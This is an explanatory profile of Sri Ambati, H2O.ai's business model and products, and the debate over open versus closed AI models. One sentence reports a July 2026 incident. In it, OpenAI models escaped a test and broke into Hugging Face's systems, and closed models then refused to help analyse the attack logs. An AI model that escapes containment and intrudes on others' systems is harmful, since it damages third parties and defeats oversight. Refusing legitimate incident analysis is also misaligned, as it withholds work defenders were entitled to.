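# Sri Ambati's public case for open-source and democratized AI

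## Sri Ambati, H2O.ai and the dispute over open models

Sri Ambati is a software entrepreneur and the chief executive of H2O.ai, a company in Mountain View, California. The company gives away machine-learning software (programs that learn from past data to make predictions) and sells a platform to banks, government agencies and other large organizations. He has argued since the company's first years that AI should be "democratized", and since 2023 that open AI models should and will prevail over closed ones. H2O.ai stands to earn more if he is right. Most of the record of these views comes from the company's website and press releases, or from interviews with trade outlets and conference hosts.

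Before H2O.ai, Ambati co-founded Platfora, a data-analytics start-up that Workday later bought, and held technical and executive jobs at DataStax, Azul Systems and RightOrder. He has a master's degree in mathematics and computer science from the University of Memphis and spent sabbaticals on theoretical neuroscience at Stanford and Berkeley, according to the biography attached to his post *Democratization of LLMs* (2023).

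### The company and its backers

Ambati and Cliff Click, an engineer who had worked on the Java programming language at Sun Microsystems, started the company as 0xdata. H2O.ai dates its founding to 2012, but VentureBeat (2014) and the analyst Matt Aslett, in *H2O.ai raises $20m series B* (2015), date it to 2011, perhaps because work on the software began before the company was fully established. The first outside investment Global Venturing records is a $1.7 million round led by Nexus Venture Partners in 2012. The company renamed itself after its product, H2O, in 2014. Its recent press releases call Ambati the founder, though in 2015 it still listed him and Click as co-founders.

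H2O itself is a library of standard statistical and machine-learning methods. It spreads a calculation over many computers at once, so an analyst can work on a whole dataset instead of a sample, using a familiar language such as R or Python. When it launched the second version, 0xdata (2013) named Netflix and the property site Trulia as early customers and reported fitting a regression to 150 million rows of data in under five seconds on ordinary hardware. Banks adopted H2O for jobs like spotting fraud, and insurers adopted it for pricing risk.

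Several of those customers also invested in the company. Commonwealth Bank of Australia led a $100 million investment in November 2021, which valued H2O.ai at $1.7 billion according to the company and $1.6 billion according to VentureBeat. Wells Fargo is also both a customer and an investor. H2O.ai's press release *H2O.ai Joins Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) lists Capital One, Goldman Sachs, New York Life and the chip maker Nvidia among its other investors. H2O.ai has raised $256 million in total. The total had already passed $250 million in 2021, so the company has disclosed very little new investment since the language model boom began.

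All the user counts come from H2O.ai itself. The company told its 2019 conference that 6,400 companies had used H2O in 2016 and 18,000 in 2018 (BigDATAwire, *Keeping the Big Picture In Sight at H2O World*, 2019). It claimed 20,000 organizations by late 2021 and "over 20,000" in August 2026, so either growth flattened or the company didn't update the figure. The count refers to organizations that use the open-source technology, most of which have probably never paid for anything.

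### How an open-core company earns money

An open-core company gives away a basic product as open source and sells proprietary products around it. The free product spreads without a sales team. If an engineer at a bank downloads it and builds something useful, the bank has a reason to pay for whatever the free version lacks. Ambati told VentureBeat in 2014 that open source had brought the company "phenomenal distribution".

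In August 2015, 3,000 businesses were using H2O and 27 of them, a little under 1%, were paying, according to company figures that Aslett collected. Three months later H2O.ai claimed 5,000 businesses and a paying share of 1 to 2%, or about 50 to 100 customers. At that stage they paid mainly for technical support. Support is hard to sell because a customer whose free software runs well doesn't need much of it, and Aslett thought the company would do better with applications for particular industries.

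The change came in late 2017 with Driverless AI, a proprietary product. The free H2O also includes some AutoML, software that automatically chooses, builds and tunes machine-learning models. Arno Candel, the chief technology officer, told BigDATAwire that Driverless AI mainly adds feature engineering, which means making new input variables from raw ones, such as using a list of card payments to count those made in the past hour. H2O.ai had estimated that preparing data takes about 90% of data scientists' time, so a tool that did part of that work was worth a licence fee.

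Since 2021 the company has sold its products together on a cloud platform. The research firm Sacra's profile *H2O.ai* lists prices starting at $6,900 a year for basic features and support, with a minimum of $200,000 for the full platform, and attributes about 40% of revenue to financial services. H2O.ai is private and these figures come from an outsider, but they are broadly plausible. Sacra also notes that the company must always decide which features to give away and which to keep, and that it can lose its community or its revenue by choosing badly.

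Ambati has two commercial interests in advocating open-source AI. More users of free H2O software mean more potential paying customers. H2O.ai also builds on language models that other organizations release, so good open models from elsewhere make its platform more valuable at no cost to the company. These interests don't make his arguments wrong, but we can't tell from his speeches whether he is motivated by conviction or sales, since either would lead him to say the same things.

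### Open source, open weights and closed models

"Open" has several meanings in this dispute, and Ambati switches freely between them. In his August 2026 statement, one sentence is about open source and the next is about open weights.

Open source has a settled meaning for ordinary software: anyone may use, study, change and share the code under its licence. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit organization, maintains the standard test, which has ten criteria, and explains them in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). For instance, a licence must permit modified versions and must not exclude any group of people or any field of use, including business. The code must also come in the form that a programmer would prefer to work on, which rules out deliberately scrambled code.

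An AI model has no exact equivalent of that code. It works through its parameters, or weights, which are numbers (billions of them in a large language model) that training adjusts automatically. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters outsiders can download and run themselves, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, is one that outsiders can use only through its owner's service, by sending questions to the company's computers and getting answers back.

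Open-source AI, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, demands more than either. The organization announced version 1.0 of its definition on October 28, 2024, the day before the conference session that Brockmeier (2024) describes in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Since nobody can do much studying or modifying without the materials, the developer must also supply:

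- information about the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", including where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it;
- the complete source code for processing the data and for training and running the system, under an approved licence;
- the parameters, under approved terms.

The same conditions apply when a developer uses the term "open source" only for the weights. They do not require developers to publish all their training data. The Open Source Initiative explains in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that developers must share any data that others can lawfully copy and redistribute, and must say where to get data that is public or for sale. They need only describe in detail the data they cannot share, such as patient records.

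In 2023 the French company Mistral released the weights of its language model Mixtral under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the model, alter it and sell the result. The Open Source Initiative approves that licence, but it lists Mixtral among the models that failed when volunteers tried out the definition. Mixtral failed because Mistral published neither the training code nor a proper account of the data. A bank can download Mixtral, run it on its own machines and fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task), but it cannot find out what the model learned from or build another like it. Pythia and OLMo, two models from non-profit research groups, passed.

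A model's licence can also keep it from being open source. *h2oGPT* (2023), H2O.ai's report on its first language models, lists ten downloadable models and labels two of them "non-commercial", a restriction that an open-source licence cannot contain.

Some critics find even this definition too lax. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, and objects that the definition lets developers keep it secret. The Open Source Initiative answers that people who modify a trained model don't necessarily start from the data, and that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to the few systems that can be trained on fully open data, excluding most medical AI. Mixtral and Meta's Llama 2 don't meet even the existing definition, so they aren't open source by either standard.

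### What the two sides want

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor see how people use them. Supporters of open models accept this and want developers to remain free to publish weights and others to remain free to run and adapt them. The signatories of the open letter that Microsoft published in July 2026, whose principles H2O.ai backs, prefer targeted legal remedies for particular abuses to "sweeping restrictions". Opponents want developers to keep the most powerful models closed. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said in a 2023 interview quoted by VentureBeat that if AI is going to become extremely potent, "it just does not make sense to open source" it. He was talking about developers' own choices, but Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the July letter as an attempt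 to head off limits that the US government might impose in the name of safety. The same month, Fortune (2026) covered talk of banning Chinese open models, which added a dispute over whose open models Americans may use. OpenAI also signed the letter, although it has kept its leading models closed, so companies do not divide neatly into the two camps.

### Three phases of Ambati's advocacy

Until 2022, Ambati focused on easier tools for data scientists. In the 0xdata announcement of 2013, he complained of a world of "algorithm-haves and have-nots", with Amazon, Google, Netflix and Goldman Sachs among the haves, and offered free software as the remedy. On this view, a lack of skill and tools held most companies back. Closed products could help with that too, and theCUBE's *Sri Satish Ambati, H20.ai* (2020) describes the company as pursuing its mission to "democratize AI" through both open and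 closed-source platforms. In BigDATAwire's *AI Democratization a Work in Progress, H2O's Ambati Says* (2022), he estimated that 1% of companies or fewer can truly make use of their data, and expected the rest to need another 10 to 20 years.

That interview appeared on November 17, 2022, less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2023 and 2024 Ambati turned to open language models. Candel (2023) announced h2oGPT on April 19, 2023, in *Building the World's Best Open-Source Large Language Model*. H2O.ai released it alongside LLM Studio, a tool for fine-tuning language models without writing code. By May 8 Ambati was writing that every organization needs to own its GPT, and that every nation, state and city needs one too. The have-nots of 2013 had lacked algorithms, but the worry was now that a few companies would own the models, a problem that easier software does not solve by itself.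 In 2024 H2O.ai added small open models of its own, H2O-Danube and H2O-Mississippi.

The third phase, which began gradually in 2025, is about sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or organization runs and controls on infrastructure it chooses, though sellers use the term in different ways. In February 2025, Ambati was still focused on the theme of the previous two years in *The Battle for AI* (2025), where he interpreted Elon Musk's recent $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI as a fight over who gets to control AI. By May, he was promising US federal agencies "Sovereign AI" that they could control on their own terms. The promise appeared in the press release *H2O.ai Achieves FedRAMP® "In Process" Designation at High Impact Level*, which concerned a government security review for cloud products.

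Ambati did not coin the phrase "sovereign AI". Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, traces the phrase's worldwide spread to early 2024 and names Nvidia, an H2O.ai investor, as a primary driver and beneficiary. Ambati ties the phrase to the 2023 argument about open models. He said in the August 2026 press release that sovereign AI "is only possible with open weights". H2O.ai also changed its description of itself, from "the open source leader in Generative AI" in May 2025 to "the sovereign enterprise AI platform" in August 2026.

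## What he means by democratizing AI

Ambati has promised to "democratize" AI in every phase of his advocacy, but he doesn't always mean the same thing by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, sorted the ways AI companies use the word and found four:

- wider use, so that more people can work with AI tools because the tools are cheap and simple enough;
- wider development, so that more people can build AI systems or adapt them;
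- wider sharing of profits, so that the money AI earns reaches people outside the companies that own it;
- wider control (they call it governance), so that the people AI affects have a say in how others build, release and use it.

These goals can conflict. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from using it, and a malicious user could use it to find poisons. If the public had a say, it might restrict the tool and ask only that the medicines reach everyone, so giving more people control would mean letting fewer people use it. Seger and colleagues put control first because they think spreading AI is good only if the people it affects want it spread. They suggest that anyone who just means "make available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility" instead.

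Ambati usually just means that more people should be able to use AI, and many others use the word the same way. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined research papers that use the word and found that 75% didn't state what democratization was for and 59% didn't state what would bring it about. When researchers did give a goal, it was mainly to let more people use the technology, especially people without expertise.

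### From Grandmasters to grandmas

Ambati gave his clearest account of widening the use of AI in the November 2022 interview with BigDATAwire. "Our core mission is to democratize AI," he said. "So how do I get from the Grandmasters to grandmas using AI." Grandmasters hold the top rank on Kaggle, a website that runs prediction contests, and H2O.ai was working with 33 of them. Its deep-learning tool, Hydrogen Torch, included templates from Grandmasters such as Philipp Singer, an H2O.ai employee then ranked third on Kaggle. Ambati called this "digitizing their best practices". Hydrogen Torch was meant to give a competent data scientist the abilities of a Grandmaster, and Driverless AI was meant to give a business analyst those of a data scientist.

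AutoML does this by automatically trying the models and settings an expert would try, which programmers have listed in advance. Suppose an analyst at a phone company wants to know which customers are likely to leave. She supplies a table of past customers with a column recording who left. The software trains many kinds of model with many settings, tests each on rows it has kept back, and ranks the results. The product page *H2O-3* shows that this takes a few lines of Python in the free library. The analyst names the file, the column to predict and a time limit (60 seconds in the company's example), and gets back a leaderboard of models.

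The software can't check whether the data make sense. If one column in the phone company's table records calls to the cancellations desk, the winning model will do very well in testing but be useless in practice, because a customer who makes that call has already decided to leave. Ambati understands this, and in the same interview he said he was not a proponent of "citizen data science", the movement to have people without training build their own models. The analyst he describes is still a "data-savvy person who is not fooled by the early results". He also wanted better data education, and warned that people read their existing assumptions into data.

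In 2022 H2O.ai was still a long way from reaching grandmothers. It was extending expertise step by step to less expert staff in organizations that already employed analysts. Ambati also measured progress by companies. He thought 99% of them were not yet making real use of their data and needed "adoption, simplification, and cultural transformation". Those companies are all potential H2O.ai customers.

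Seger and colleagues list Driverless AI under wider development, next to similar no-code tools from Microsoft, Google and Amazon, because the analyst builds her own model. All are commercial products. Neither wider use nor this kind of wider development requires open source, and ChatGPT, a closed product, has probably done more to get grandmas using AI than anything H2O.ai has released. Openness matters more when people want to change a model, for example by fine-tuning it on their own machines with H2O.ai's free LLM Studio.

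### A million billionaires

In June 2024 Ambati spoke at Collision, a technology conference in Toronto. *There’ll be a million billionaires on this planet because of AI* (2024), a summary by the organizer, Web Summit, quotes him as saying, "We have democratized AI." Nineteen months earlier he had expected that to take another 10 to 20 years. Chatbots had spread enormously in between, so the remark is defensible if he meant wider use of AI, but in 2022 he had been talking about companies using their own data.

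He added that democratized AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) was "right around the corner" and would create "abundance". He predicted "a million billionaires on this planet because of AI".

The million people in this forecast are about one in 8,000 of the world's population, and together they would own at least a quadrillion dollars. The forecast would be right whether everyone else became much richer or no better off, so it isn't a forecast of broadly shared wealth. The most generous reading is that AI will make fortunes for far more founders and investors than earlier technologies did, which would spread wealth within a small class. Ambati then turned to competition, saying that a company that doesn't use AI "won't be in the top 100 companies in the world", a list that has only 100 places however widely AI spreads.

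Ambati's forecast includes no mechanism for sharing AI's profits, though people who want to share them usually propose one. Seger and colleagues discuss philanthropy, taxes that pay for a basic income, and payments to the writers and artists whose work goes into training data. They also describe the Windfall Clause, a company's advance promise to donate much of its profit if that profit ever exceeds, say, 1% of the world's economic output.

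He could have made a better argument from his own products. H2O-3 is free, so a bank that uses it to cut fraud losses keeps all the savings. This spreads the value of AI beyond its developers, although the first to benefit are the bank and its shareholders.

### Who decides

Some of Ambati's language sounds like a demand for public control. In a May 2024 keynote in San Francisco, which Campus Technology covered in *Global Gen AI Community Calls for Open Source AGI* (2024), he compared AGI to music and mathematics and called it "generational wealth". He said it "belongs to the community, and in open source", because open source gives it "the most freedom and the most innovative capacity".

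Mathematics belongs to everyone in the sense that anyone can use a theorem, though nobody votes on theorems. Ambati's reason for open source is also about use rather than voting, since freedom and innovation benefit the people who build things. He didn't name a body that would represent the community or any decision it would make. GPT Dao, the group behind the conference, offered its members a platform for proposing changes and voting on them, so the audience was familiar with the idea of collective decisions.

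Ambati makes a similar claim on H2O.ai's website, where he says AI "should be like water". The company adds that nations have fought over water because "whoever controls it controls everyone downstream", and says it wants AI to be "owned by everyone, not rationed by a few".

Water is an odd choice for this argument because a river's supply is limited. The people who share it need courts, councils and water boards to decide who may draw how much, and they ration it in a drought. A downloaded model isn't scarce in that way, because one person's copy takes nothing from anyone else's. The computing power needed to train and run large models is scarce, but the comparison doesn't address who should allocate it.

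Open release spreads one kind of control, because the developer can't take back a model that others have copied. This checks the power of a few companies and is probably what Ambati has in mind. But each holder controls only their own copy. A patient has no say over the model her hospital uses to read her scans, and the public has no say over whether a developer should publish a dangerous model. Seger and colleagues make a related point about Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI and objected to "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the technology. They note that he was defending his company's choice to release its models and did not address who should make such a choice.

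Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Democratic AI is Possible*: to democratize AI effectively, developers must let democratic processes govern it. They cite as first steps Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, which asked members of the public to help write the principles for a chatbot. Anthropic keeps its leading models closed, so a closed developer can, at least in this case, do more to widen control of AI than an open one. Ambati's argument does not allow for this possibility.

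H2O.ai controls its own free software, as companies usually do. In 2026 it announced that it would remove four components from the open-source edition of H2O-3. It invited users to object in an online forum but kept the final decision. As with other open-source software, users who disagree can take the last version that contains the components and maintain it themselves, if they have the engineers.

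### What H2O.ai gives away and what it sells

On its page *H2O.ai is Democratizing Artificial Intelligence*, the company promises AI for everyone, "Not just a select few", and names its proprietary Driverless AI as the way to provide it. The table lists the terms for each main product.

| Product | What it does | Terms | Are the training data public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O-3 | Machine-learning library with AutoML | Free, Apache 2.0; paid edition for production use | Not applicable: users bring their own data |
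| Driverless AI | AutoML with automatic feature engineering | Sold; 21-day free trial; free academic licences for non-commercial use | Not applicable: users bring their own data |
| h2oGPT | Chat and document-search software, with fine-tuned language models | Free; code and models of 7 to 40 billion parameters under Apache 2.0; research variants of 30 and 65 billion parameters for non-commercial use only | H2O.ai published fine-tuning data; other organizations trained the base models |
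| H2O-Danube | Small language models | Free weights, Apache 2.0 | No, only a breakdown by category |
| H2OVL-Mississippi | Small models that read images and documents | Free weights, Apache 2.0 | No, only counts of examples by task |
| Enterprise h2oGPTe | Platform for using language models on an organization's documents | Sold, proprietary | Depends on the model the customer runs |
| tabH2O | Ready-trained model for predictions from tables | Hosted service with a free tier; paid private installations | No, only a general description of the synthetic data |

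H2O-3 is the only product in the table that is plainly open source and still under active development, and its free edition is shrinking. From version 3.46.0.12, the company said, users will need the paid H2O-3 Secure to run H2O-3 on Hadoop, Spark or Kubernetes, which are systems for running software across many computers, and to use the MOJO runtime, which lets other programs run a finished model. Its stated reasons are that fixing security flaws takes more and more work and that large enterprises are the main users of these features. Older versions, AutoML and the full set of algorithms stay free. *H2O-3 OSS vs H2O-3 Secure* also lists access controls, automatic model documentation and guaranteed support as available only to paying customers. A student or a single analyst loses little from these changes, but a small company that wants to put a model into daily use loses more.

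Driverless AI is out of reach for most individuals. A reseller prices it at £5,000 per unit per month on Digital Marketplace, the British government's purchasing site (*H2O.ai Driverless AI Licences*). According to *Driverless AI License and Version Support*, customers need a valid licence to run the program and the scoring pipelines that produce predictions from finished models, so customers who stop paying can lose the use of models they built. H2O.ai's standard terms for its paid products also forbid customers to modify the software, reverse engineer it or publish benchmark comparisons.

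The company shares its language models more freely. *H2O-Danube-1.8B Technical Report* (Singer, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2024) says that releasing the weights would help with "democratizing LLMs to a wider audience economically". That phrase is accurate if it means cheaper use. *H2O-Danube3 Technical Report* (Pfeiffer, Singer and colleagues, 2024) describes shrinking a 4-billion-parameter chat model from 7.9 to 2.4 gigabytes by storing its weights less precisely. The model's score on a chat benchmark fell only from 6.43 to 6.31, and it runs on a modern phone without an internet connection.

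The Danube3 report also says that H2O.ai released the models "open source", but they are open-weight. Web pages made up 90.6% of the text in the first stage of training and 51.6% in the last, with Wikipedia, academic and synthetic text among the rest. The report doesn't identify the web pages. *H2OVL-Mississippi Vision Language Models Technical Report*, by Galib, Wang and colleagues (2024), is similar. They trained the Mississippi models on 37 million pairs of images and text, using eight graphics processors for 240 hours. Many universities could afford to repeat this training if they had the data.

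h2oGPT came closer to full openness, partly because H2O.ai didn't train the base models. It fine-tuned models from groups such as EleutherAI, which had documented their data, and published its own filtered set of conversations. The non-commercial research variants probably owe their restriction to Meta's first LLaMA models, which Meta had offered only to approved researchers. The project has since stopped: Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, lists the h2oGPT repository as archived, with its last change in October 2025.

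H2O.ai's newest model, tabH2O, is the hardest to reconcile with Ambati's advocacy. He co-wrote the report on it, *TabH2O* (Pfeiffer, Gordeev and colleagues, 2026). The model reads a table of examples and predicts the missing entries in one step, with no training on the user's data. It builds on TabICL, an open-source model with a permissive licence and, for its first version, published pretraining code. At launch, H2O.ai offered an account on a hosted service or an installation through its sales team, but no weights to download. The Next Web's *H2O.ai launches tabH2O, a foundation model that makes predictions from tabular data* (2026) notes that regulated industries can run it on their own premises, so a paying bank keeps control of its data. In the company's own test on 300 datasets, where a lower average rank is better, tabH2O scored 2.55 and the free H2O AutoML 4.18. The newest version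 of TabICL beat both with 2.12, so the best free tool for this job probably comes from TabICL's developers.

### A shared model for catching abuse

H2O.ai calls its work on social problems "AI for Good." One of these projects shows what sharing with a community can involve. In early 2020, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, later one of H2O.ai's largest investors, noticed that people were sending tiny payments to attach abusive messages. *Detection of Abuse in Financial Transaction Descriptions Using Machine Learning* (Leontjeva, Richards and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 8,000 customers received several potentially abusive messages within three months. The messages ranged from crude jokes to serious threats.

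The bank already had a filter for offensive words, but a former partner can frighten someone without using any. So the bank built a model that assesses the relationship between sender and receiver. It rates each message for signs such as threats, insults and anger, then uses a month of ratings and the replies to estimate how likely the relationship is to be abusive. One version also uses the previous two months. Staff review the cases it flags. Commonwealth Bank (2023) said the model finds about 1,500 high-risk cases a year, and in November 2023 the bank offered the model and source code free to any bank worldwide.

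H2O.ai hosts the release, *Abuse in Transaction Description Detection (AITD)*, under the Apache 2.0 licence. It contains two trained models and the code for running them on a bank's own records. The version that uses three months of history was tested on a month of data not used in training. About two in three of the relationships it flagged were abusive (a precision of 0.68), and it caught about three in four of the abusive relationships (a recall of 0.74). That is accurate enough to help a human reviewer but not nearly accurate enough to close accounts automatically.

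The release leaves out the training code and the training data, which are real customers' messages and had to stay private. Another bank can score its transactions with the model but can't use the package to retrain it on its own confirmed cases. Because the model learned from Australian customers, it may miss threats in another country's slang. In Seger and colleagues' terms, the project democratizes the use of AI a good deal but its development only a little.

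No other bank appears to have said publicly that it uses the model. iTnews' *Commonwealth Bank details transaction abuse detection method* reports that Australia's other three big banks had turned to their own analytics. American Banker's *How one bank uses generative AI to fight domestic abuse* describes different measures at other banks, such as a button at Westpac for reporting a message, but doesn't name any that have adopted the model. A bank might use the model quietly to avoid warning abusers, but the public package is still at version 0.1.0, and its FAQ section contains only a note that it will be filled in from feedback.

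## Why he says open models will win

In 2023 Ambati and his colleagues expected open models to become good enough for business use, and they now are for many tasks. In February 2025 he went much further and wrote that open models would surpass closed ones, but that hadn't happened by December 2026.

### Four reasons to run a model yourself

In *h2oGPT*, the 2023 report on H2O.ai's first language models, Ambati and 14 co-authors gave four reasons to prefer open models to hosted ones such as ChatGPT: privacy, customization, cost and availability.

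A hospital that runs a downloaded model can keep its patients' records in the building, whereas users of a hosted model must send their data to someone else's servers. Closed suppliers have since partly addressed this problem. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft service whose customers hold the encryption keys, and systems from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that run disconnected from the companies' main networks. The ordinary versions still leave data exposed to American legal demands, so privacy remains a good reason to run a model on one's own machines.

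The h2oGPT paper says users should be free to adapt a model and change the code around it. Closed suppliers allow some customization. OpenAI, for example, tailors its models to partner countries' languages and public services, but the partners can't inspect or modify the underlying model.

Ambati also argued from cost. Hosted services charge for use, while users of an open model can expand on their own machines without paying the provider more. They still have to pay for processors, electricity and engineers. In a survey of developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), infrastructure or computing costs were the most commonly named challenge, at 27%. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to exaggerate either figure.

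A hosted service can go down or refuse a request, and a July 2026 incident strongly supports Ambati's case on availability. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, the leading closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*.

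He and his co-authors also wrote that every nation, state and city needs its own GPT, because language models are useful in fields such as health care, science and education. That is a reason for a city to have access to a language model, but not to have its own, just as cities use spreadsheets for many purposes without needing their own spreadsheet program. The case for having its own model is stronger for a community that the market neglects. Mozilla gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that built its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market.

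### How H2O.ai built h2oGPT

The authors estimated that training a language model from scratch usually takes weeks or months on dozens or hundreds of graphics processors, and they expected other groups to develop better designs soon. They fine-tuned existing models instead, chiefly GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, and Falcon, with 40 billion.

To turn these into chatbots, H2O.ai took conversations people had written for the Open Assistant project, scored them with another model, and dropped the low-scoring ones. It trained on the rest using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it.

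A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. If W is one of these matrices and x is the list of numbers coming into it, the original model computes Wx. With LoRA, it computes

Wx + sBAx

where s is a scaling factor and A and B are two thin matrices. Training changes only A and B. In one layer of the 40-billion-parameter model, W turns 8,192 inputs into 9,216 outputs and so contains about 75 million numbers. A squeezes the 8,192 inputs down to 8, and B expands those 8 into 9,216 outputs, so A and B together contain only about 139,000. Across the whole model, H2O.ai trained 55.5 million of 41.4 billion parameters, or 0.13%.

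This made fine-tuning cheap. When the numbers were also stored less precisely, a single 48-gigabyte card was enough for the largest commercial model. But according to the paper, a model mostly learns style from fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models kept the original models' weaknesses in factual accuracy, reasoning, mathematics and code.

The 2023 scores show how much h2oGPT depended on the model it was built on. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, guessing scores about 25%. The 20-billion-parameter h2oGPT scored 33.6%, the 40-billion-parameter version 54.2% and GPT-4 86.4%. The improvement from 33.6% to 54.2% almost certainly came from replacing GPT-NeoX with Falcon, neither of which H2O.ai had made.

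The authors admitted that fully permissive open models were "not as capable as certain closed-sourced offerings". They predicted that these models would improve and become "more and more suited for commercial applications". This modest forecast was a good one. The research firm SemiAnalysis scored open and closed models on a composite of four benchmarks, relative to the best result of each period. Meta's Llama 2 scored 39.9 in 2023, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2024, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 94.1, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

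### From good enough to inevitable

Ambati published *The Battle for AI* in February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 model was only weeks old. He called closed AI "a relic of the past" and open-source AI "the inevitable future". He argued that DeepSeek and Mistral had challenged the idea that the best AI needs secrecy and billion-dollar data centres, and that open models already outperformed closed ones in "cost, efficiency, and adaptability". He thought closed companies could not resist the shift to open models, because businesses and governments wanted privacy and control.

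In the essay, Ambati gave OpenAI a "staggering $40 billion valuation", but investors had valued it at $157 billion the previous October. He probably confused its valuation with the $40 billion that SoftBank planned to invest, which Bisnow's *OpenAI Securing $40B In New SoftBank Funding* reported two days before the essay appeared. The error makes Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid look like more than twice OpenAI's value, when it was well below the last valuation. OpenAI's *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025) announced the investment that March, at a valuation of $300 billion. A year later, OpenAI (2026) put its valuation at $852 billion. A valuation measures investors' hopes, but these investors evidently didn't think that closed business models were "under siege", as Ambati had written.

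His claim about efficiency has stronger support. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly an eleventh of its estimate for GPT-5, which Epoch labels speculative. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch's capabilities index, 148 and 150. However, Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5, and matching a result usually takes less computation than reaching it first.

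The weakest part of the essay is the word "inevitable". Banks and governments can demand open models, but somebody has to spend a lot of money training one and then give it away. Ambati credited "community-driven development", yet the leading open models come from companies that publish finished weights. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the training-data information the Open Source Initiative requires. Outsiders can adapt such models but can't help build them the way programmers help build the Linux operating system.

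A company that publishes the weights of one model can still withhold those of the next. Alibaba, for example, has published the weights of many Qwen models but offered the larger Qwen3-Max only as a service. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert called the long-term future of open models "more of an economics question" than one of ability.

### How far behind open models are

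On December 3, 2026, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the scores of the best open models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

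Many buyers would never notice a three-month lag, but the lag has gone up and down without disappearing. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it was released in 2024, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured the lag in the same way and predicted that open models would catch up on that date. Raschka happened to measure the lag that day and found the best open model still three months behind.

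The size of the gap depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026, puts it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Questions from public tests can leak into training data, so the private figure probably better reflects how the models handle unfamiliar work. The same analysis dates the smallest gap to around January 2025, the month before Ambati's essay. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at 6 to 7 months.

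Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, led a ranking for building web pages and scored within half a point of OpenAI's best model on tasks in a computer terminal. Mozilla collected these results, mostly from the developers themselves. In professional office work, K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo rating points, which means graders should prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

Ambati set no date for open models to take the lead, so he could still be right. But these figures cover only models the public can use, and closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

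### Are large models a commodity?

In July 2026 Ambati made a different argument in *H2O.ai’s Small Vision-Language Models Surpass 2.4 Million Monthly Downloads*, a press release about the company's Mississippi models for reading documents: "The large model is becoming a commodity." He said the value is in small, specialized models that customers own and run where their data is, instead of renting a large model by the token (the unit of text that hosted services charge for). This is a better argument than the one in the 2025 essay, because it can be right even if closed models keep their lead.

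A product is a commodity when buyers don't much care who made it. Older levels of AI capability have become commodities, but the newest hasn't. By Mozilla's count, the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. In another essay for Interconnects, however, Lambert observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model, and that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up".

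Open models aren't reliably the cheaper choice either. *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026), by the data company Village, identifies the most capable model at each of 201 budgets per task. An open model was the most capable at 41% of the budgets in June 2026 but at only 3% by the end of October, after OpenAI had released two cheaper models. The share had also fallen earlier, from 32% at the end of 2024 to 7% at the end of March 2025, weeks after Ambati wrote that open models outperformed closed ones on cost.

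Village used the prices of hosted services, though its analysts note that open models can be cheaper on a company's own hardware. They also looked for the best model at each price, but a company with one repetitive job needs only the cheapest model that does the job properly. Small models have their advantage in jobs like this.

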